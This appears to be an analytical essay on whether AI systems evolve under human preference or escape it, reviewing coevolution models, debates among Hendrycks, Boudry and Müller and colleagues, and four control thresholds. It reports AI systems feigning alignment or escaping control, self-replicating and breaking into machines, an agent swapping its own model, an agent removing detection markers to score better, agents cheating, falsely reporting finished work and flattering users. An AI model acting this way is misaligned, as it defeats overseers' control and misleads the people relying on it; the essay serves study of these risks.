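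In the coevolution model, each AI instance is either aligned, meaning it uses an amount c of its resources to provide a service to people, or self-directed, meaning it uses everything for its own replication. In a fraction p of AI generations, a failure affects every instance in a lineage, for example because they all use the same faulty weights. People then restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. A lineage can also restore some of its instances itself.

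Helping people therefore works like insurance, since it costs a lineage some growth in normal times but helps it recover from disasters. If people offer no other reward, the share of aligned behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(a/h)/r,

where r is 2s − 1, a is the lineage's capacity to restore itself and h is people's capacity to restore it. Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1.

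With failures in 2% of generations, a 10% penalty, perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the share is 20%. If targeting accuracy (s) falls to 95%, the share falls to about 15%, and below about 86%, it is zero. Even with perfect targeting, the share reaches zero once the lineage's own capacity is about a fifth of people's. Dependence on people isn't enough by itself, because if aligned systems make people better able to support every AI lineage, their self-directed rivals get the same benefit without giving anything up for it.

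The conditions that favour alignment can also weaken over time. A growing AI population may have to share a limited human capacity for restoration, and people may leave checking AI behaviour to others. Even if some alignment survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from declining. These results depend on simple assumptions about how AI affects human population growth, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

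The coevolution paper also examines direct human control, in which people cut the replication of systems they judge to be self-directed. Systems can respond by complying, by making themselves look aligned (display) or by replicating outside human channels (escape). In the paper's example, complying reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and people misjudge 10% of the systems that don't use display or escape. The table shows the growth of each type relative to a self-directed system that faces no penalty.

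| Cut in replication | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is weaker, systems do better by ignoring people. If it is more severe, it does too much harm to compliant systems that people punish by mistake, while systems that successfully pretend to comply escape it. Judging systems more accurately helps more than punishing them more harshly. If the error rate were 5% instead of 10%, the paper's formulas would favour compliance at any penalty above about 11%.

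Alignment established this way may not last after people lose control of replication. Suppose people no longer favour the systems that help them, and helping people makes a fully aligned type replicate 5% less than a self-directed type in each generation. Over 50 AI generations with few common failures, the aligned type's size relative to the self-directed type falls to about 8% of what it was.

The agent-directed model adds a reason to expect rapid change. Lo and Zhao simulated a population after a change in its environment and measured how long it took to recover 99% of the growth it had lost through outdated behaviour. This took about 145 generations with selection alone, 22 when agents also passed on what they learned, and 6.2 when they also tried one new variant per generation.

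If the evaluator has the wrong target, selection can eventually correct the population, but this can take many generations. Suppose the environment favours choosing one action 60% of the time, while the evaluator's target is 55%. With the simulation's other settings, in the long run the agents' shortfall by the evaluator's standard halves in less than one generation. But the population's real shortfall in growth halves only about every 68 generations, as a lineage that already behaves correctly takes over.

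In the agent-directed model, a mistaken evaluator guides the search, but real results determine reproduction, so selection can correct the evaluator's mistakes. Harris's deception example lacks this correction because the people whom the systems mislead also decide which systems reproduce. Even when real results determine reproduction, selection corrects behaviour only towards whatever reproduces best, which in the coevolution model can be a system that does nothing for people.

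## When fitness stops reducing to human preference

It is hard to say whether human preference explains the success of deceptive systems in Harris's model, because people preferred each system they rewarded but would have chosen differently if they had known more. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers face the same ambiguity when they argue about whether AI systems are already evolving by natural selection or people are still breeding them, much as they breed dogs.

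### Competition as natural selection

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that market competition already amounts to natural selection among AI systems and will tend to favour selfish ones. A system is selfish in this sense if it spreads its own information to the detriment of others, whatever its motive. An AI that takes over a clerk's job can therefore count as selfish even if it has no awareness of the clerk.

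Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so Hendrycks expects them to do better and other companies to copy them. A company is also less likely to switch off an agent that its daily operations depend on.

People choose these agents, but Hendrycks argues in an appendix that they often have little real choice, because they have to keep up with competitors. If we count choices made under that pressure as natural selection, rather than as the artificial selection that breeders practise, then "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

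Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both use a slow model that they can inspect, and 6 if both use a faster one that they can't. If only one company switches to the faster model, it earns 12 and the other earns 3. Each company earns more by switching, whatever the other does, so competitive pressure leads both to use the faster model and earn less than before.

Fitness still reduces to human preference in this example, because each company wanted the extra income. Anyone who knew the payoffs and knew that the companies wanted money could have predicted which model would win. Hendrycks is right that a series of choices can lead to an outcome nobody wanted. That is a different problem from losing control of the choices, though it may be just as dangerous.

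### Domesticated or feral

Boudry and Friederich object that the step from natural selection to selfishness relies on a change in what "natural selection" means. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, but breeders who want meek dogs often kill aggressive ones or keep them from reproducing. Selfishness is expected only when selection is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses which traits to keep.

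Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. They consider today's AI systems domesticated, but domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The danger that Hendrycks describes would arise if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations.

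Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not erode safety, citing aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer as companies competed. Airline customers care about safety, and the security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But this pressure depends on people noticing failures. Plane crashes are widely reported, but if a company's agent stops refusing harmful requests, the company may notice only that the agent gets more done.

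Biologists also disagree about whether human control defines domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others, and that domestic species arose through a wider range of interactions than human control alone. National Geographic gives blackberries and feral hogs as examples of domestic populations that often live outside human control. If Lord and colleagues are right, an AI system could be thoroughly adapted to life among people without people controlling how it spreads.

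AI systems can also do the selecting, and do it deliberately. Boudry and Friederich suggest that very capable systems might plan their own evolution. A modest version already exists in the shopping experiments by Laurito and colleagues, where the models compared the texts before choosing and often disagreed with the human choosers. So if human preference doesn't explain a success, it doesn't follow that blind selection does, or that selfish systems will result.

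### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry take a position between those of Hendrycks and Boudry. They agree with Boudry that controlled breeding differs from evolution in the wild, but think current research is moving AI from the breeder scenario towards the ecosystem scenario. They argue that in an ecosystem, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

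One of their main examples is the open-weight model, which anyone can copy and change cheaply. They say that when so many users, hobbyists and competitors decide which versions succeed, the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that these people are still breeders, however many there are, and that their varied tastes make it less likely that AI systems will all evolve towards one dangerous type.

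Boudry is right that having many people choose doesn't make selection blind, but varied tastes are only a partial safeguard. On Hugging Face, for example, fine-tunes by many separate developers drifted towards English-only use. People who want an agent for different jobs may all want one that needs little supervision. Their uncoordinated choices could then push AI systems in the same direction.

Müller and colleagues also argue that selection continues after a company releases a model. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms may then favour whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters, and attackers may favour skill at hacking. Boudry accepts this but replies that these are human purposes too.

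This reply is convincing for attackers, because someone who fine-tunes a model to break into computers wants exactly that ability. It is less convincing for messages that get past filters, because the person who runs the filter wants to stop them and the sender may not know which features helped. If a program produces thousands of variants and keeps sending those that get through, the filter's weaknesses determine which variants those are, even though the program runs because the sender wants to reach people.

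Müller and colleagues argue that farmers breed animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which hardly affect whether they can control the animal. AI developers, they say, select for intelligence, which has given people control over other species. Boudry replies that developers have improved chess programs for decades without making them any harder to control.

Chess programs show that skill doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape, but they can only move pieces, so they are a poor guide to agents that can run commands, train models and rent computers. Irregular's agent replaced its own model because it had the ability and the access, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it wanted to escape anyone's control.

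Boudry sent a short version of these arguments to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published it in July 2026 as *Domesticated, not feral*, together with a reply. *Domesticated, not feral* calls the original paper's assessment of how close the danger is "overstated". Müller and colleagues answer that models have already copied themselves in tests, both without an explicit request and by breaking into other machines. They concede that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They also want governments to act on the most pessimistic expert view, because experts disagree and the worst outcome could be the collapse of society.

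In a later response, Boudry objects that this kind of precaution ignores the benefits lost by giving up a technology. For example, he blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the most urgent measure. Müller and colleagues go further and call for centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems that is "absolute and complete", in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. That would rule out releasing open-weight models as developers do now, since anyone who downloads one can copy it.

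The same response also argues, less convincingly, that a deceptive model has no stake in deceiving anyone because its future spread doesn't depend on deception. A model doesn't have a stake as an animal does, but its spread can still depend on whether it deceives people. If a model falsely reports that it has finished a job and the customer believes the report, the customer is more likely to keep using the model. Boudry's earlier essay makes the better point that AI companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, but this lowers a model's fitness only if people detect the deception.

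If AI systems escaped, their history would still affect how they behaved. Boudry notes that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have bred AI systems from the start. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. An escaped assistant might likewise stay helpful for some time. But fine-tuning can remove a refusal in a single step, and a criminal building an AI worm would have no reason to start with a tame model.

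### Who is breeding whom?

Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, the compound that makes users high. Boudry thinks the question is as misleading as the claim that dogs' genes manipulate their breeders.

The history of both plants mostly supports Boudry. Sugar beet belongs to the same species as beetroot and chard, which people have bred for their roots and leaves. Growers have bred cannabis with very little THC because they wanted fibre. In each case, people who wanted different things got different plants, as we would expect if their wishes explained the result.

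Cannabis is a harder case than sugar beet because a drug can change how much its users want it. If a survey found that heavy users preferred strong cannabis, that preference would explain what they bought, but their cannabis use would be part of the reason they had it. A chatbot that flattered people until they found ordinary conversation dull would create the same problem. To test fairly whether fitness reduces to human preference, we would need to know what people wanted before they used the product.

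The economist Tyler Cowen is fairly relaxed about selection by consumers. In March 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* compared AI customers with animals choosing mates. Customers who like OpenAI's models buy the next ones, which gives OpenAI more money to develop similar models. This favours usefulness but also sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Armies might instead favour extreme obedience, but Cowen thinks the danger there would come from bad people giving the orders.

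Mate choice can spread a preference that harms the chooser. In Cowen's example, some women prefer men who sleep around, and their sons may do the same and have many children. This spreads the women's genes, including any that contribute to the preference, even though the men make bad partners. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the market for AI models, because a model doesn't pass on its customers' tastes.

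Something comparable could happen when models choose the training text for other models. Aden-Ali and colleagues found that students trained on text selected by a model with a certain preference acquired that preference. If those students then selected the training text for the next models, a trait and a preference for it could spread together, whether or not any customer liked either. Nobody appears to have shown this over many rounds, but it could make selection by consumers less benign even if consumers themselves didn't change.

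### Pointers, rats and weeds

Darwin's *unconscious selection* is breeding by people who don't plan to change a breed. A man who keeps pointers tries to get good dogs and breeds from the best of them, without expecting to alter pointers in general. If many owners do this for a century, the breed changes considerably.

AI companies could easily select for a trait without meaning to. Suppose developers keep the versions of a chatbot that users rate highly, and users give slightly higher ratings to answers that agree with them. After many versions, the chatbot might flatter everyone. Human preference would still explain this unintended result, because the same process would have produced a blunter chatbot if users disliked agreement.

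Other species live among people even though people don't want them. Rats thrive in barns because there is grain to eat and somewhere to nest. In rice paddies, one kind of barnyard grass has come to look so much like young rice that farmers miss it when they weed by hand. The farmers' choices strongly affect this grass, but in the opposite way to what they want, because more careful weeding gives the lookalike a greater advantage over weeds that are easier to spot.

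A new lineage can even start inside a domesticated animal. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes a cancer that spreads between dogs as living cells. It began in a dog's tissues, escaped the controls that normally limit cell growth, and has since evolved as a separate lineage. Dog breeders control which dogs mate, but they didn't choose to create this cancer. Rainey doesn't think today's language models have become independent in this way, because they change through retraining and persist without reproducing by themselves.

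The farmer's preferences can't explain which rats live in the barn. A defender of the reduction claim could say that the farmer prefers to have rats, because a rat-proof barn would cost more than the grain they eat. That may be a sensible description of the farmer's budget. But brown rats have displaced black rats across much of Europe since the eighteenth century, and the farmer's tolerance of rats would have explained the opposite outcome equally well.

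The same move would protect the reduction claim from any evidence about AI. An operator who didn't limit the number of agents would count as preferring the surplus copies, and someone who never updated a television box would count as preferring whichever of two rival worms took it over.

Hendrycks's broad use of "natural selection" has a similar weakness. If every choice under competitive pressure counts as natural selection, then so does a company's choice of the safest model because its customers demand safety. Natural selection alone would then give us no reason to expect selfish systems, since the traits selected would depend on what customers and competitors rewarded.

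### Four possible thresholds

There are at least four places where we could say that AI fitness stops reducing to human preference.

1. *Copying.* No person decides on the individual copy.
2. *Standard.* No person set the standard by which one system beats another.
3. *Preference.* Human preferences no longer predict which lineage grows.
4. *Control.* People cannot stop the growth.

Robotics provides a precedent for treating how systems are copied separately from how they are judged. *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021) sorts evolving robots into four types by whether people help select them and whether people help reproduce them. For instance, people might judge robots that a machine builds unaided, or assemble robots whose success nobody judges. Similarly, the Darwin Gödel Machine makes new agents without human approval but scores them on tests that people wrote.

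The preference threshold needs more care, because a preference can predict a system's success without causing it. For example, people may come to like whichever model their software uses by default. We can tell the difference with the rough test for the grades of human involvement, by considering what would have spread if people had preferred a rival. The preference can belong to anyone with a say, but we have to identify it before looking at which system spread.

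This also gives a way to test the reduction claim with data. Let g be how fast a system grows, w how much people want it and what it gives them, and z any other trait. If w captures everything people want, the claim implies

Cov(g, z | w) = 0,

which means that among systems people want equally, those with more of any other trait shouldn't grow faster on average. Suppose customers rate 40 models equally for quality, price and everything else they care about. A popular agent toolkit puts 20 of them on the first page of its list, in an order that nobody thought about. If use of those 20 doubles in a year while use of the others rises by 20%, preference can't explain the difference.

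In a real test, the first 20 models might be better in some way that the ratings missed. If researchers checked enough traits, some would also correlate with faster growth by chance. They could reduce both problems by randomly shuffling the list and repeating the comparison.

### Applying the thresholds

The table applies all four thresholds to the six cases. For distillation, it covers only developers who deliberately choose a teacher.

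| Case | Copying: no person decides | Standard: no person set it | Preference: doesn't predict the winner | Control: people can't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that pick models | Crossed | Disputed | Disputed | Not crossed |
| An agent that replaced its own model | Crossed | Disputed | Disputed | Not crossed |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine | Crossed | Not crossed | Disputed | Not crossed |
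| Traits passed on by distillation | Not crossed | Not crossed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Copies and habits in fleets of agents | Crossed | Disputed | Disputed | Not crossed |
| Models that copy themselves | Crossed | Disputed | Disputed | Not crossed so far |

The standard that agents use to pick models is in dispute, because a router follows a budget and a measure of quality that people chose, while an agent with an open list of models may follow only habits from its training. Human preference usually predicts which model an agent will pick when one is clearly better or cheaper, but wording or list order can decide between models that customers like equally.

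*An agent that replaced its own model.* The operator set a standard for kelp queries, but nobody set one for the rest of the new model's behaviour. Someone who knew what the operator wanted could predict that the new model would answer kelp queries well, but not that it would stop refusing something the old model refused.

In the main experiments in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the researchers wanted better coding agents and got them. But in a separate run on invented tool calls, the agent that removed the markers used to detect those calls outscored the one the researchers would have preferred.

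When developers distill one model into another, their preference for skill predicts which teacher model they choose, but not any hidden traits the student inherits. Whether humans control the spread of these traits is disputed, because a developer can delete a student model on its own machines but can't recall one whose weights are public.

When an operator asks a fleet of agents for a working service, the request sets a standard for the copies the service needs, but not for any extra copies. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread among agents even though their instructions forbade it, so predicting from human preference would have given the wrong result. People still decided how many agents ran.

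*Models that copy themselves.* Researchers told most of these models to replicate, which partly set the standard for success, and the researchers' choices also explain which models spread in the tests. With a worm, nobody set the standard by which one variant would reach more devices than another, and once its author could no longer command it, nobody's choices would explain which variants spread. The control entry could change, because it depends on the tests having been closed and on there being no known population of copies on strangers' machines.

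### Which threshold fits the dispute?

The preference threshold fits the reduction claim best, because that claim is about why some AI systems do better than others. The other three thresholds can be misleading about this. A thermostat turns the heating on and off without a person deciding each time, but the temperature still follows what its owner wants, so crossing the copying threshold shows very little. People can set a standard that rewards something they don't want, as the researchers did when they penalised invented tool calls. People can also be unable to stop something they chose, such as the spread of a model whose weights they published.

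The control threshold is probably more important for safety. If a harmful lineage is growing, whether people can stop it matters more than whether they once wanted it. This threshold is also closest to the feral condition that Boudry and Friederich warn about. But showing that people can still stop an AI system doesn't show that human preference explains its success, just as a farmer's ability to get rid of rats by burning down the barn doesn't show that he wants them.

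In five of the six disputed cases, human preference explains reasonably well why a system gained work, copies or descendants, but not why a particular trait or habit spread with it, or why one of two equally liked systems won. The sixth case, models that copy themselves, is the only one where preference could stop explaining the growth of a whole lineage, and this hasn't yet been seen outside tests.

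Human selection can produce traits that nobody wanted. People bred some dogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe, but humans still selected those dogs. This example fairly supports the claim that fitness reduces to human preference if the claim is only about whole lineages, not individual traits. It offers little reassurance about AI, though, because a model that people chose for good reasons can still do harm if it has stopped refusing harmful requests or has learned to cheat.

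Someone defending the view that fitness reduces to human preference can also say that preferences eventually decide what spreads, as they did when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's router from free accounts. We would then have to specify the period over which preferences should predict growth. A year might be long enough for customers' preferences to remove a fault they notice, but preferences would never remove a hidden trait that doesn't annoy anyone.

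Hendrycks could make the opposite objection, that the preference threshold is too demanding. In the two-company example, preferences predict the winner perfectly, yet both companies end up worse off. If the faster model were also dangerous, the fact that each company wanted it would not make it safe. This is a good reason not to treat the reduction claim as a test of safety, but it doesn't make the claim false.

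Müller and colleagues could add that by the time anyone has measured the preference threshold, it may be too late to act. That is a reason for regulators to step in earlier, for instance when a system can first make copies without approval. Rana and Singh propose rules of this kind, including bans on unsupervised self-deployment and autonomous acquisition of cloud computing. They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, adapters and other parts that can persist. If those records also included the available alternatives and what the people in charge had asked for, researchers could check whether the systems that spread were the ones people wanted.
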